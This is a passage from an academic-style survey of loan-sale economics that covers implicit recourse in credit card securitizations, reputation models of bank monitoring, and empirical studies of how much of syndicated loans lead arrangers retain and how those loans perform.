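Sponsors of card securitizations also kept an ordinary share, usually set by contract at 4 to 7 percent. Levitin (2013), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, argues that this share was not what kept them careful, and that on its own it would have encouraged them to take risks. Investors receive at most the interest they were promised, and the issuer keeps whatever the pool earns beyond that. The issuer also controls the accounts, so it can raise customers' interest rates, which leads some customers to pay more and others to default.

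Suppose investors are owed 104 and the pool will certainly bring in 110 if the issuer leaves rates unchanged. If the issuer raises them, the pool brings in 120 half the time and 98 half the time, an average of 109. The issuer keeps any surplus and bears 5 percent of any shortfall.

- If it leaves rates alone, it earns 6.
- If it raises them, it earns 16 half the time and loses 0.30 half the time, an average of 7.85. The investors lose 2.85 on average.
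- If it expects to cover the whole shortfall, raising rates earns it an average of only 5, so it leaves them alone.

Issuers raised rates sharply on existing balances until Congress largely banned the practice in 2009. But they more often raised a customer's rate from 13 percent to 30 percent than to 130 percent. Levitin attributes this restraint to the issuers in effect guaranteeing the whole pool, which he describes as 100 percent retention. The inference is plausible but indirect. Competition and the law also limit what a lender can charge, and as Levitin discusses, banks that did not securitize their card debt raised rates too.

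### What makes the promise credible

No court will make the sponsor pay, so it pays only if doing so is worth more to it than the money. According to Levitin, the large card issuers could not have found enough funding without securitization, and the trusts would have wound down without the issuers' new balances. An issuer that let investors take heavy losses would have endangered its own funding. The promise was credible because the sponsor needed to raise money from the same investors again. *Loan Sales, Recourse, and Reputation*, by Gorton and Haubrich, applies the same reasoning to banks whose reputation might substitute for holding a loan to maturity.

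In the running example, compensating the buyer for one default costs the bank 0.08, and being trusted saves it 0.0044 on each loan it sells. If buyers would never trust the bank again after one broken promise, it should pay only if it expects to sell at least 18 more loans of this kind, and more if it is impatient. If ten of its loans default at once, it needs to expect about 180 more sales. A bank that keeps its promises when only a few loans default may therefore break them in a crisis, when keeping them costs the most and its future is most in doubt.

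A seller that depends less on the loan sale market has less reason to cover buyers' losses. This might explain why a guarantee was hard to detect in Gorton and Pennacchi's sample, while card banks gave theirs openly. A large bank that sold a few weeks of a loan could fund the next few weeks some other way, but a card bank with most of its balances in trusts had no other way to fund them.

### Who pays for the promise

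The bank's other creditors bear part of the cost and may not know about it. Suppose a bank reports 100 of assets and 8 of capital, and has sold another 100 of loans that it will support if necessary. Its depositors and bondholders see 8 of capital backing 100 of assets, but the same capital also backs the 100 of loans the bank sold. If the sold loans lose 4 and the bank covers the loss, half its capital is gone.

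Shareholders can also gain from support that causes a net loss. For example, a weak bank might have assets of 100 and deposits of 97. Supporting its trust would cost 4 and have a 50% chance of saving a securitization business worth 7.5.

| | Does not support the trust | Supports it and succeeds | Supports it and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank | 100 | 103.5 | 96 |
| Depositors receive | 97 | 97 | 96 |
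| Shareholders receive | 3 | 6.5 | 0 |

Support is worth 3.25 to the shareholders on average, so they prefer it to the 3 they have for certain. The bank spends 4 to gain 3.75, and the depositors, or the government that insures them, lose an average of 0.50.

This is a danger mainly when the bank is close to failing, so Higgins and Mason tested whether the characteristics that usually predict a firm's default also predicted which card banks provided support. Mostly they did not. The banks that provided support were smaller than other card banks, but they had higher and steadier returns and more liquid assets. At least in the 1990s, the banks that kept their promises seem to have been the ones that could afford to.

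### The supervisors' response

The practice was well known by the mid-1990s. In 1997 an equity analyst at PaineWebber, whom Higgins and Mason quote, pointed out that sellers had always made up the difference when a pool fell short, and wondered how long regulators would keep treating these deals as sales.

The Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had already warned in 1996 that a bank which propped up loans after selling them would need capital against the entire pool. Supervisors repeated the point in 1997 and 1999. In 2002 the American banking agencies issued joint guidance with examples of what they would treat as implicit recourse:

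- selling assets to a trust for less than the price in the contract
- buying them back for more than they are worth
- exchanging good loans for bad ones
- adding protection against losses that the contract does not require

Most of the 17 support events fit one of these descriptions. No regulator or accountant had made the sponsor put the loans back on its balance sheet in any of them.

Higgins and Mason found no open support events after 1998, which they attributed to the rules rather than to less interest in supporting deals. Sponsors could still help less visibly. The bank generally bears the loss when a card balance goes unpaid because of fraud, while the trust bears it when the customer cannot pay. A bank can therefore spare its investors a loss by recording a doubtful case as fraud. Vermilyea, Webb and Kish (2008), in *Implicit recourse and credit card securitizations*, used annual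 data from 2001 to 2006 and found that banks reported more fraud losses when their securitized portfolios were performing worse. This looks like hidden support, though fraud and ordinary defaults could also rise together for other reasons. Vermilyea, Webb and Kish expected the Basel II capital rules, then only proposed, to strengthen the incentive to provide such support.

An accounting change in 2010 dealt with the problem more directly by bringing most card trusts back onto their sponsors' balance sheets. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued guidelines on step-in risk, the risk that a bank will support an entity without a contractual duty to do so. The committee asked banks to identify such entities and assess the likely cost, but set no automatic capital charge. Higgins, Mason and Mordel (2019), in *Asset sales, recourse and investor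 reactions to initial securitizations*, studied how investors responded when firms securitized assets for the first time. They concluded that keeping such deals off the balance sheet may be inappropriate, given how investors perceive the sellers' contingent liabilities.

A supervisor that stops implicit recourse also removes one of the bank's reasons to monitor. In the running example, a bank that sells 80 percent of a loan stops monitoring if the supervisor forbids the guarantee. If the supervisor instead allowed the guarantee but required the bank to hold capital against it, it would protect the bank's creditors and preserve the monitoring. To do this, the supervisor would have to be able to tell how much the bank had promised.

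## Reputation as a substitute for a stake

A bank that keeps no part of a loan and promises its buyers nothing may still monitor the loan if a default would lower the price of the loans it sells later. In the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, practitioners usually gave this answer to worries about loan sales. Winton and Yerramilli built their model to find out when this argument holds.

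### A bank that sells every loan

In the model, the bank makes one loan each period, sells it, and then decides whether to monitor. Monitoring costs m and raises the chance of success from p to p + Δ, as before. A successful project pays X and a failed one pays C. Suppose the borrower accepts any terms, so the loan repays all of X. The bank values each unit of cash today at 1 + β and a payment of 1 next period at δ. The discount factor δ is close to 1 for a patient bank.

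Buyers cannot see whether the bank monitors, and a retained share would not reassure them because the bank could quietly sell it. But they can see whether the bank's last loan defaulted. The bank has a poor record if it did and a good one if it did not. The record is a noisy sign of monitoring, because some monitored loans default and many unmonitored loans do not.

Let V(good) and V(poor) be the value of all the bank's future profits with each record. Monitoring raises the chance of having a good record next period by Δ, so the bank monitors only if

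δΔ[V(good) − V(poor)] ≥ m, or V(good) − V(poor) ≥ m / (δΔ).

The value of a good record cannot exceed this minimum either. If it did, the bank would always monitor, even after a default. Buyers would realise this and pay the same price whatever the record, so a good record would be worth nothing. The bank must therefore be indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring, and it must monitor less often after a default than after a success.

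A good record pays off through the price of the next loan. The largest possible gap in price is Δ(X − C), which arises if buyers are sure that a bank with a good record monitors and a bank with a poor one doesn't. The bank values that gap at Δ(1 + β)(X − C). Reputation can therefore make the bank monitor only if

m ≤ δΔ²(1 + β)(X − C).

In the running example, with β = 0.02 and δ = 0.95, the limit is about 0.0015. Monitoring costs 0.01, nearly seven times as much. For the bank to monitor, a good record would have to be worth 0.21 to it, but the record can be worth at most 0.031. A more patient bank would not monitor either, since the limit is still only 0.0015 when δ is 1. The same bank does monitor if it holds a third of the loan.

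A small effect of monitoring, Δ, weakens reputation in two ways. Buyers pay only slightly more for a monitored loan, and the bank's record is weak evidence of whether it monitored. A retained share has only one of these problems. Dividing the limit by the benefit of monitoring, Δ(X − C), gives δΔ(1 + β), the largest fraction of the benefit that monitoring can cost if reputation is to sustain it. That is about 5 percent in the running example, where monitoring would be worth doing at any cost up to 100 percent of the benefit.

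### A loan for which reputation works

Reputation works better when monitoring makes a large difference. For a risky loan with p = 0.6, Δ = 0.3, X = 1.4, C = 0.6 and m = 0.05, and the same β and δ, the limit is 0.070. This exceeds m, so reputation can cover the cost of monitoring.

| | Last loan repaid | Last loan defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| How often the bank monitors | Always | 28% of the time |
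| Chance that the next loan succeeds | 90% | 68.5% |
| Price of the next loan | 1.32 | 1.15 |

The price gap is worth 0.175 to the bank, exactly m / (δΔ). The bank would always monitor if buyers expected less monitoring after a default, because the gap would be wider, and would never monitor if they expected more, because the gap would be too narrow. The buyers' beliefs are therefore correct only at 28 percent.

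Over many periods, this bank has a good record 87 percent of the time and monitors 91 percent of its loans. Starting from a good record, its future profits are worth as much as a steady 0.260 per loan. It would make 0.276 if it could commit to monitor and 0.082 if it never monitored. It falls short of 0.276 because a bank that monitors still loses its good record through bad luck after one loan in ten.

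Winton and Yerramilli consider this arrangement fragile. A bank that is indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring has to monitor exactly as often as buyers expect. If the cost of monitoring or the risk of the loans changes and buyers are slow to notice, their expectations will be wrong.

### Harsher buyers and fuller records

The limit depends on how buyers respond to a default. If buyers in the running example never trusted a bank again after a single default, a clean record would be worth 0.211, just above the 0.2105 needed, and the bank would monitor. But one monitored loan in twenty defaults anyway, so after about twenty loans, on average, the bank would lose its reputation for good and stop monitoring. Winton and Yerramilli set aside such punishments as unrealistic, since defaults rarely exclude a lender from the market permanently. Such punishments also require many separate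 buyers to agree on them and stick to them.

A bank that makes many loans has a more informative record. Suppose the bank in the running example makes 100 independent loans each period, and buyers treat its record as good if no more than seven default. Monitoring all the loans raises the chance of a good record from 21 to 87 percent. A good record could be worth up to 3.06 to the bank, so the reward for monitoring could reach about 1.9, against a cost of 1. Reputation might then be enough to make the bank monitor, although it is not enough with a single loan. The benefit disappears if the loans tend to default together, because a recession would then give even a careful bank a bad record.

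### Holding less after a good record

Some banks can commit to a share, for example because the loan contract forbids a sale or because the dealers who trade the loan would notice one. For these banks, the record and the share work together. A bank that keeps a share α monitors if

δΔ[V(good) − V(poor)] + αΔ(R − C) ≥ m.

With no record to protect, this is the earlier condition for a retained share. With a valuable record, a smaller share is enough.

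Once a bank can commit to keeping part of a loan, monitoring 28 percent of the time is no longer an equilibrium. A bank that is indifferent about monitoring would prefer to monitor if it kept even a tiny share. Buyers would see that share, conclude that the bank will certainly monitor, and pay 1.32 instead of 1.15 for the rest. A default would then cost the bank almost nothing, so a good record would lose its value.

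In the best equilibrium that remains, the bank always monitors, but it keeps more of the loan after a default than after a success. Buyers pay the same price in both cases, so the only advantage of a good record is that the bank ties up less money.

For a well-secured loan with p = 0.65, Δ = 0.3, X = 1.20, C = 0.90 and m = 0.02, a bank so short of cash that β is 0.30 would have to keep 22 percent of every loan if it had no reputation, at a cost of 0.079 per loan. A bank with a reputation keeps none of the next loan after a success and 20 percent of it after a default. Only one monitored loan in twenty defaults, so its average cost is about 0.0035 per loan.

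The bank's need for cash has to be this extreme because a good record only saves the bank the cost of holding a share. If that cost is low, so is the reward for monitoring. For the secured loan, β has to be at least 0.27. It would have to be about 0.59 in the running example and about 0.64 for the risky loan.

In the running example with β = 0.02, a bank with a good record could keep one percentage point less of its loan only if the record were worth 0.0063. The record would be worth that much only if a bank with a poor record had to keep about 62 percent of its loan. Buyers have no reason to insist on 62 percent when they know that one third is enough.

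If a bank that can commit doesn't meet this condition, it keeps the same share of every loan, whatever its record. This is sometimes better than relying on reputation. For the risky loan at β = 0.02, keeping 21 percent earns the bank 0.271 per loan, compared with 0.260 from reputation alone. At β = 0.10, keeping a share earns 0.275 and reputation alone would earn 0.285, but the bank is worse off because its ability to commit prevents it from relying on reputation alone.

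Winton and Yerramilli also find a less attractive equilibrium, possible for some loans, in which a bank with a good record keeps a share and monitors, while a bank with a poor record sells the whole loan and does not monitor. A bank with past defaults may therefore keep either a larger share or none.

In the first of these equilibria, a legal minimum share would tie up more of the bank's money without improving its monitoring. If the bank with the secured loans had to keep at least 5 percent, it would keep 5 percent after a success and slightly more than 20 percent after a default. A minimum is more useful where banks could not otherwise commit to keeping a share, because enforcement makes the share credible. A bank with a poor record could then keep a large enough share to have a reason to monitor every loan.

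### Why monitoring fails in a boom

Suppose now that demand for loans occasionally jumps. The bank can make three loans to meet the extra demand or make its usual one. Buyers see how much it lends but not how much borrowers wanted. Monitoring three loans costs three times as much as monitoring one, but a good record is worth no more than before because the bank expects to make one loan in most future periods. For risky loans, monitoring all three costs 0.15, while the reward through the bank's record is still 0.05. Any bank that meets the extra demand therefore stops monitoring.

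Buyers understand this and pay only 1.08 for each loan. Whether the bank expands depends on how many unmonitored loans it could sell. A bank with a good record earns as much from one loan at 1.32 as from four at 1.08. A bank with a poor record would get only 1.15 for its loan, so it does better by expanding once it can make 1.85 loans. The table assumes that a boom occurs in one period out of ten, and it shows the best outcome for the bank where several are possible.

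| Demand in a boom, relative to normal | Bank with a good record | Bank with a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.85 times | Lends its usual amount and monitors | Lends its usual amount and sometimes monitors |
| 1.85 to 4 times | Lends its usual amount and monitors | Meets the demand and does not monitor |
| Over 4 times | Meets the demand and does not monitor | Meets the demand and does not monitor |

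The bank could still have an incentive to monitor during a boom if booms were common enough for it to expect large volumes in future too. For the risky loan, large volumes would have to be the normal state, occurring at least 72 percent of the time.

A bank that can commit to keeping a share of its loans can continue monitoring by keeping a larger share. The record of the bank with secured loans gives it enough incentive to monitor only one loan, so the shares it keeps have to provide the incentive for the others. If demand triples, the bank keeps 15 percent of its loans instead of none when its record is good, and 21 percent instead of 20 percent when its record is poor.

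Winton and Yerramilli conclude that a fully rational model of reputation cannot explain the whole boom before 2008. Buyers in their model know that banks are cutting corners on monitoring and pay less for the loans, whereas many investors in the boom seem to have been more trusting.

### Sellers who are honest by nature

Buyers in this model learn nothing lasting about the bank, because all banks are alike and a default only changes what buyers expect next time. Hartman-Glaser (2017), in *Reputation and signaling in asset sales*, instead treats reputation as buyers' belief about the seller's type. Some sellers always report truthfully, while strategic sellers do so only when it benefits them. The seller privately learns whether its loan is good and can signal quality by keeping a share, as in Leland and Pyle's theory. Buyers find out after the sale whether the report was true, so one lie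 permanently reveals that a seller is strategic.

A seller with a better reputation can keep less of a loan it reports as good. But a better reputation also leads strategic sellers to lie more often. A simplified example without retained shares shows why lying becomes more tempting. Suppose half of all loans are good and worth 1.10, the other half are bad and worth 0.70, and strategic sellers always claim that their loans are good. If buyers think the seller is 90 percent likely to be honest, they pay 1.06 for a loan it calls good. If they think the seller is only 50 percent likely to be honest, they pay 0.97. Lying about a bad loan gains the trusted seller 0.36 and the other seller 0.27. A strategic seller with a good reputation has to weigh this larger gain against losing that reputation.

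The two theories predict opposite effects of reputation on behaviour. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a bank with a good record monitors at least as well as one with a poor record. In Hartman-Glaser's, a strategic seller becomes less reliable as buyers trust it more. Part of the difference arises because Hartman-Glaser's seller has to report honestly on a loan that already exists, while Winton and Yerramilli's bank has to monitor the loan later. Both theories predict that a good reputation and a small retained share often go together, so that pattern cannot show which is right.

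### What happens to lead arrangers after defaults

Reputation can discipline a lender only if the lender suffers for poor performance. Gopalan, Nanda and Yerramilli (2011), in *Does Poor Performance Damage the Reputation of Financial Intermediaries?*, tested whether lenders do in the market for syndicated loans. They combined data on loans by US lenders to US firms between 1990 and 2006 with 1,929 large bankruptcy filings. They classified a lead arranger as hit by large bankruptcies in a given year if its outstanding loans to firms that filed that year exceeded 10 percent of the amount it normally arranged annually. They then measured what share of its loans the arranger kept the following year.

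The main estimate compares loans to the same borrower from arrangers that had and had not been hit, controlling for year, loan size and arranger size. It covers 8,199 loans, including some with only one lender.

| Arrangers and years | Extra share kept after large bankruptcies, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangers | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Smaller arrangers | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Largest 5 percent of arrangers | −2.5 | 5.1 |
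| Arrangers with over 25 percent of the borrower's industry or state | −7.2 | 6.7 |
| Years when many arrangers were hit | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Other years | 6.4 | 3.3 |

An increase of 4.9 points is about 12 percent of the median share of 41 percent. (The paper gives 12.8 percent, but it divides by a figure that its summary statistics list as the standard deviation.) The estimate probably understates the damage, because 23 of the 88 arrangers hit for the first time stopped syndicating loans within a year. Other lenders, especially large, diversified ones, also became less likely to join the loans of an arranger that had been hit.

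Other explanations fit less well, because a bank that lost capital in the bankruptcies, or whose managers had become more cautious, would be expected to keep less of its new loans, not more. The share that arrangers kept also rose mainly when the bankruptcies came early in the life of the loan or involved loans with low interest rates, which suggests that buyers reacted to signs of carelessness. But the main estimates are too imprecise to establish these differences or the difference between years in the table. An alternative method finds all three differences significant. It allows for the many loans an arranger keeps entirely, but does not compare loans to the same borrower.

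Smaller arrangers kept larger shares of their loans after defaults, as the model predicts for banks that can commit to a share and badly need cash. This does not show that the prospect of keeping more made them monitor better beforehand. Gopalan and colleagues describe their study as a test of a necessary condition for reputation to work.

The largest arrangers handled nearly half of the loans and seem to have suffered no penalty. One explanation is that lenders depend on them too much to avoid them. When Enron collapsed, some lenders accused J.P. Morgan of hiding the company's condition and using a syndicated loan to reduce its own exposure. Gopalan and colleagues cite press reports that many of the lenders hesitated to take legal action because they feared being shut out of future deals.

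Another explanation is that buyers already know what to expect from large banks and learn little from a few defaults. Ross's research gives this some support. Three banks controlled over half of the US commercial loan market, and a borrower's share price rose more when one of them made the loan, especially if outsiders found the borrower hard to assess. These banks also charged lower interest rates. Ross used borrowers' locations to separate the effect of the bank from the kind of borrower it attracts, and concluded that the three had a particularly strong reputation for screening and monitoring.

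Market power can therefore support reputation or undermine it, depending on whether the bank has power only over its borrowers or also over its loan buyers. The bank in Winton and Yerramilli's model is a monopolist towards its borrowers, which gives it profits to lose, and its buyers can reduce those profits by paying less for its loans. A bank that also has power over its buyers has just as much to lose, but nobody can take those profits away.

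### Reputable sellers of complex securities

In *Complex Securities and Underwriter Reputation*, Griffin, Lowery and Saretto (2014) tested the conventional view that banks protect their reputations, using $10.1 trillion of securities backed by mortgages, corporate loans and other debts. The securities of more reputable banks did no better than others, and a higher proportion of the capital in them ended up in default. In their model, a bank with a high reputation may sell complex securities that do badly in a downturn. *Do Banks Always Protect Their Reputation?* (2014), which summarises the research, quotes Goldman Sachs's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as an example of the conventional view. He told Congress that "if our clients believe that we don't deserve their trust, we cannot survive."

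Winton and Yerramilli's formula gives one reason a record of good years may be worth little. Suppose monitoring the risky loan made a difference in only one period out of ten, so its average effect fell from 0.3 to 0.03. Monitoring would still be worth up to 0.024 per loan, a tenth of its previous value, but the monitoring cost that reputation could support would fall to a hundredth of its previous level, or about 0.0007.

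Deku, Kara and Marques-Ibanez (2018), in *Do Reputable Issuers Provide Better-Quality Securitizations?*, followed 4,247 European mortgage-backed securities issued between 1999 and 2007. Those from reputable issuers generally had fewer late payments and downgrades, but in the boom of 2005–2007 reputable issuers sold worse pools than the others. This supports the idea that booms weaken the effect of reputation, but it does not fit the prediction that banks with poor records are the first to lower their standards.

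A much older boom fits that prediction better. *Going for Broke* (2022) examines securities from the 1760s backed by mortgages on West Indian plantations. Underwriters with a high reputation almost stopped issuing them towards the end of the boom, and their securities kept 17.5 percent more of their value in the bust, mostly because the mortgages were better to begin with. But investors did not distinguish between reputable underwriters and others. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a good reputation is worth protecting only if buyers respond to it, by paying more or by accepting a smaller retained share. If investors in the 1760s did neither, something else must have restrained these underwriters.

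### What reputation needs

For the risky loan, the largest possible reward for monitoring is 0.070 and the cost is 0.05. Anything that cuts the reward by more than 28 percent removes the incentive to monitor, and this can happen in several ways in the model.

- The seller needs a lasting identity. A bank with a 30 percent chance of leaving the market before its next sale has too little reason to monitor. In the model a new bank starts with a good record, so a bank that could reopen under a new name after a default would lose almost nothing. To prevent this, reopening would have to cost at least 0.175, or buyers would have to treat newcomers as if they had a poor record.
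- Buyers need a visible record that depends on monitoring. They have to know which seller stood behind each past loan and whether it defaulted. Lenders in the syndicated market can look this up, and some reportedly keep their own rankings of lead arrangers.
- The seller needs future profit to lose. Winton and Yerramilli (2015), in *Lender Moral Hazard and Reputation in Originate-to-Distribute Markets*, an earlier version of their paper, add a rival that sometimes competes for the same borrower. Competition lowers the interest rate the bank can charge, and reputation is less likely to sustain monitoring when a rival appears more often or is more likely to have a good record of its own.
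- The seller needs patience. For the risky loan, δ must be at least 0.68. A bank that expects to fail soon, or whose managers care only about this year's bonus, may fall below that.
- The volume of business needs to be stable. A seller that suddenly handles much more than it expects to handle in future can gain more by neglecting today's loans than its record is worth.

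## What the evidence shows about retention and monitoring

If retained shares work as the theory predicts, borrowers should default less often when the originator keeps more of the loan. Economists have tested this mostly on syndicated loans, because databases record how much of each loan the lead arranger took. Comparing default rates on loans with large and small retained shares can mislead in either direction. If arrangers keep more of the loans that every lender already knows to be good, large shares will go with few defaults even if nobody monitors. If the other lenders insist that the arranger keep more when the borrower worries them, large shares will go with many defaults even if the arranger monitors well.

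### Which borrowers require a larger share

Amir Sufi found in 2007 that the lead arranger held about 10 percent more of the loan when the borrower made no public filings. The incentive constraint predicts this, because monitoring such a firm costs more. Leland and Pyle's signalling account predicts it too, because the arranger knows more about the firm than the other lenders do.

Lead arrangers also keep less of a loan to a firm they have arranged loans for before, which supports the view that the share motivates monitoring. A share kept for that purpose should shrink as the relationship continues, because the arranger has less left to find out, whereas a share kept as a signal should grow, because the arranger's private knowledge of the firm grows with each loan. Sufi interpreted the pattern this way, and Mora (2010), in *Lender Exposure and Effort in the Syndicated Loan Market*, found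 the same pattern after allowing for how often the firm had borrowed. The evidence is not conclusive, since the other lenders may simply have come to trust an arranger that knows the firm well.

### Shares set by a bank's own limits

Mora studied 6,204 loans to US companies between 1990 and 2006 and checked whether the borrower later defaulted. The lead arranger kept 28 percent of the loan on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. In an ordinary regression that controlled for loan terms and the firm's finances, the arranger's share was only weakly linked to default, and the link could easily have arisen by chance.

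Mora then looked for differences in the share of a loan that a bank keeps that had nothing to do with the borrower. US law generally stops a national bank from lending more than 15 percent of its capital to one borrower, and banks typically set lower limits of their own. In 52 bank filings from 2010, the internal limit averaged half the legal limit and ranged from 7 to 100 percent of it. So a bank with a tight limit may keep 20 percent of a $100 million loan, where a bank with a loose limit would keep 50 percent.

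Banks seldom publish these limits, so Mora inferred them from the stakes each bank had kept over the previous three years, and used only the part of the lead share that the limits predict. By this estimate, keeping 18 percentage points more of a loan lowers the chance of default by about 3 points, a large effect given that about 9 percent of the borrowers in the database defaulted. The estimate (−0.164, with a standard error of 0.089) just misses significance at the usual 5 percent level. When Mora combined each borrower's loans into a single observation, the estimate was −0.560. Keeping another 18 points would then prevent about 10 defaults per 100 borrowers, more than actually occurred, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

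The method also requires that a bank's limits affect defaults only through the share of the loan it keeps. A bank that usually keeps large stakes may also employ better loan officers, and its borrowers would then default less however much of a particular loan it kept. Mora's estimates hold up with controls for the arranger's size and financial condition. They also pass a standard test that compares limits inferred from loans the bank led with limits inferred from loans it only joined. But both sets of limits come from the same bank, so better loan officers would distort both.

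### Telling monitoring from selection

Fewer defaults could also reflect selection, if arrangers keep only a small share of the loans they privately know to be bad. Mora separates selection from monitoring by comparing different kinds of loans and banks.

When a bank keeps 18 percentage points more of a loan, the chance of default falls by about 3.9 points for credit lines and 2.3 points for term loans, though only the first estimate is statistically significant. Mora reads the difference as evidence of monitoring, because a signal of quality should matter equally for both. Much of the bank's work on a credit line comes after signing, since the borrower draws money when it needs to and the bank can restrict access if the firm's condition worsens. On a term loan, the borrower receives all the money at the start. The two estimates are close enough that the difference is only suggestive.

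Comparing banks that are short of cash with other banks can help show whether selection or monitoring is the main problem. Suppose a bank arranges ten loans and privately knows that two are bad. If it has plenty of cash, it can pass on the two bad loans and keep the rest. If it is short of cash, it has to pass on good loans too, so the loans it passes on are better on average. Loans arranged by banks that are short of cash should therefore perform better than others if selection is the main problem, but worse if monitoring is, because those banks keep smaller shares.

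Mora measures a bank's exposure to cash shortages mainly by the credit it has promised but not yet paid out. Banks that had promised more kept smaller shares of their loans, and smaller shares led to more defaults, as the monitoring account predicts. Contrary to expectation, banks with more liquid assets did not keep larger shares. For a given share, loans from banks that had promised more did not perform significantly better, so there was little sign of selection overall. Among credit lines, where the evidence for monitoring is strongest, they did perform slightly better, which suggests some selection. A typical difference between banks in promised credit went with about one fewer default per 100 borrowers.

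Loans with more covenants also had larger lead shares, and their borrowers' performance was more sensitive to the size of that share. A covenant helps lenders only if someone notices when it is breached, so these findings are also consistent with monitoring by the lead lender.

These tests compare hidden effort with hidden knowledge, but the effort could come before or after the loan. A bank that expects to hold half of a loan has more reason both to screen the borrower carefully and to monitor it. Of the three, the test on credit lines comes closest to isolating monitoring, because a bank can cut off a credit line only after granting it.

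### Monitoring measured directly

Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021) measured monitoring directly instead of inferring it from defaults. Their study, *Bank monitoring*, is the source of the earlier figure that about 20 percent of loans involve a site visit or an outside appraisal. They found that lead banks that kept larger shares of their loans monitored more, as Holmstrom and Tirole's theory predicts.

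This correlation does not establish that a larger lead share causes more monitoring, since a difficult borrower may both lead the other lenders to demand that the bank keep a larger share and give the bank more to check. The study also found that borrowers violated covenants more often when the lead share was higher. Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2020), in *The Myth of the Lead Arranger's Share*, regard this as consistent with their finding that the loans arrangers keep perform worse. Good monitoring could also explain it, because a bank that checks the accounts more often will find more violations.

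In a smaller exercise, Blickle and colleagues found that the arranging bank actively monitored fewer than 10 percent of loans. Most arrangers appeared to rely on third parties, such as the borrower's auditors. If arrangers do little monitoring on a typical loan, selling their share can reduce monitoring only slightly.

### What arrangers still hold after the loan closes

Sufi and Mora measured the share that the arranger took when the lenders signed the loan. *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?*, a retitled January 2026 revision of a 2020 paper by Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, tracks what happened to that share afterward. It uses a register kept by American bank supervisors that lists the owners of every syndicated loan of at least $20 million involving at least three supervised institutions. The sample has 71,007 loans to 25,839 borrowers between 1993 and 2018.

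Banks mostly hold term loans that the borrower repays in instalments, while institutional investors, such as collateralized loan obligations and mutual funds, mostly hold term loans that fall due all at once. These funds rarely sign the original contract. Many are based offshore so that they can trade loans without paying US tax, but they might owe it if they took part in making the loans. So they agree in advance to buy, the banks pay the borrower, and the funds take over their portions days later. The average institutional loan goes from 5 lenders to about 180 within ten days.

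The next table shows the percentage of loans that the arranger had sold by the time they first appeared in the register. A loan counts as sold if the arranger held less than 0.5 percent of it. Because the register has fixed reporting dates, some loans appear within days of closing and others only after months.

| Type of loan | Seen within 10 days | Seen after 10 to 100 days | Seen after 100 to 400 days |
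|---|---|---|---|
| Credit lines | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Bank term loans | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Institutional term loans | 33% | 49% | 51% |

Arrangers that sell an institutional loan do so almost at once, often through deals they agreed before the loan existed. In Hu and Varas's model, the bank sells a little of the loan each month and then sells the rest. This pattern fits bank term loans better than institutional loans, but only a minority of bank term loans are sold completely that quickly.

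The register also helps interpret Mora's results. Her database reports the lead share for 26 percent of credit lines but only 7 percent of institutional loans, and she excluded institutional loans when measuring the share. Her findings are therefore mainly about loans that arrangers usually keep.

### One study, two conclusions

The October 2022 version of Blickle and colleagues' paper presented the findings as a challenge to the theory, but the 2026 version reaches a milder conclusion.

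| | October 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding on sales | Arrangers sell their whole stake in over 50% of term loans and 70% of institutional loans | Arrangers sell their whole stake in 3% of credit lines, 12% of bank term loans and 48% of institutional loans |
| Basis of those figures | Share of dollars lent, at any time in the loan's life | Number of loans, soon after closing |
| Arranger has no other loans to the borrower | 37% of all loans sold | 12% of all institutional loans soon after closing |
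| Performance of sold loans | Better than loans the arranger kept | No evidence that it is worse |
| Explanation | Lenders may know more than the theory assumes, or something else may motivate the arranger | Other loans, temporary holding and reputation help to motivate the arranger |

The evidence hardly changed between the two versions, which have the same number of loans and identical main estimates of how sold loans performed. The figures in the first row differ mostly because one version counts by dollars and the other by number. Counted by number, the 2022 figures are 32 percent of term loans and 61 percent of institutional loans. The figures for arrangers with no other exposure are also compatible. In 2022, the arranger had no other loan to the borrower in 25 percent of the institutional loans it had sold, and 25 percent of 48 percent is 12 percent, the figure in the later version.

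The later version also gives more weight to the arranger's total lending to the borrower. This is the better test of the theory because an arranger that sells a $500 million term loan but keeps a $50 million credit line to the same firm can still lose money if the firm fails.

### How the sold loans performed

Blickle and colleagues tested whether loans that arrangers had sold by the first reporting date were more likely to miss a payment later. They excluded loans already in trouble at that date, so that sales prompted by a default would not distort the comparison. They controlled for each loan's interest rate, size, type and maturity. Some estimates compare only loans that the same bank arranged and that first appeared on the same reporting date, and some control for the bank's internal risk rating.

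Sold loans were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to miss a payment than kept ones, and the average for all loans was about 2.4 percent. For term loans alone, the difference was smaller, at 0.7 to 1.2 points, and less certain. Given the standard errors, sold term loans were at most about half a point more likely to miss a payment than kept ones. Sold loans also traded at about the same prices as kept ones.

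Results for the arranger's total exposure to the borrower are less consistent. Loans whose arranger had less than 2 percent of its lending to the borrower at stake did no worse than loans whose arranger had over 10 percent. But when the arranger had between 2 and 5 percent, bank examiners were 2.4 percentage points more likely to give the loan a poor grade, against an average of about 10 percent. This difference disappears after controlling for the bank's internal rating, and there is no similar result for missed payments.

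These findings conflict with Mora's less than they seem to. Mora's ordinary regression also found almost no benefit from a larger retained share. The benefit appeared only when she used differences in the share that were unrelated to the borrower. Blickle and colleagues have better measures of risk, including the bank's private rating, but no similar source of variation. If arrangers tend to have trouble selling bad loans, the loans they do sell will look good by comparison even if selling weakens monitoring.

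Other research on loan sales reaches mixed results, partly because it covers different kinds of sale. Dahiya, Puri and Saunders found that a borrower's share price fell when its bank sold an existing loan, and that these borrowers later did poorly. Gande and Saunders found that share prices rose when a firm's loan first began to trade. A bank that sells a loan it has held for some time may want to end its relationship with the borrower, but a sale agreed before closing is much weaker evidence of this. Drucker and Puri found that the loans banks sell are less likely to be credit lines, and attributed this to the extra monitoring that credit lines need. Mora cautions that data on the secondary loan market consist of price quotations, not trades.

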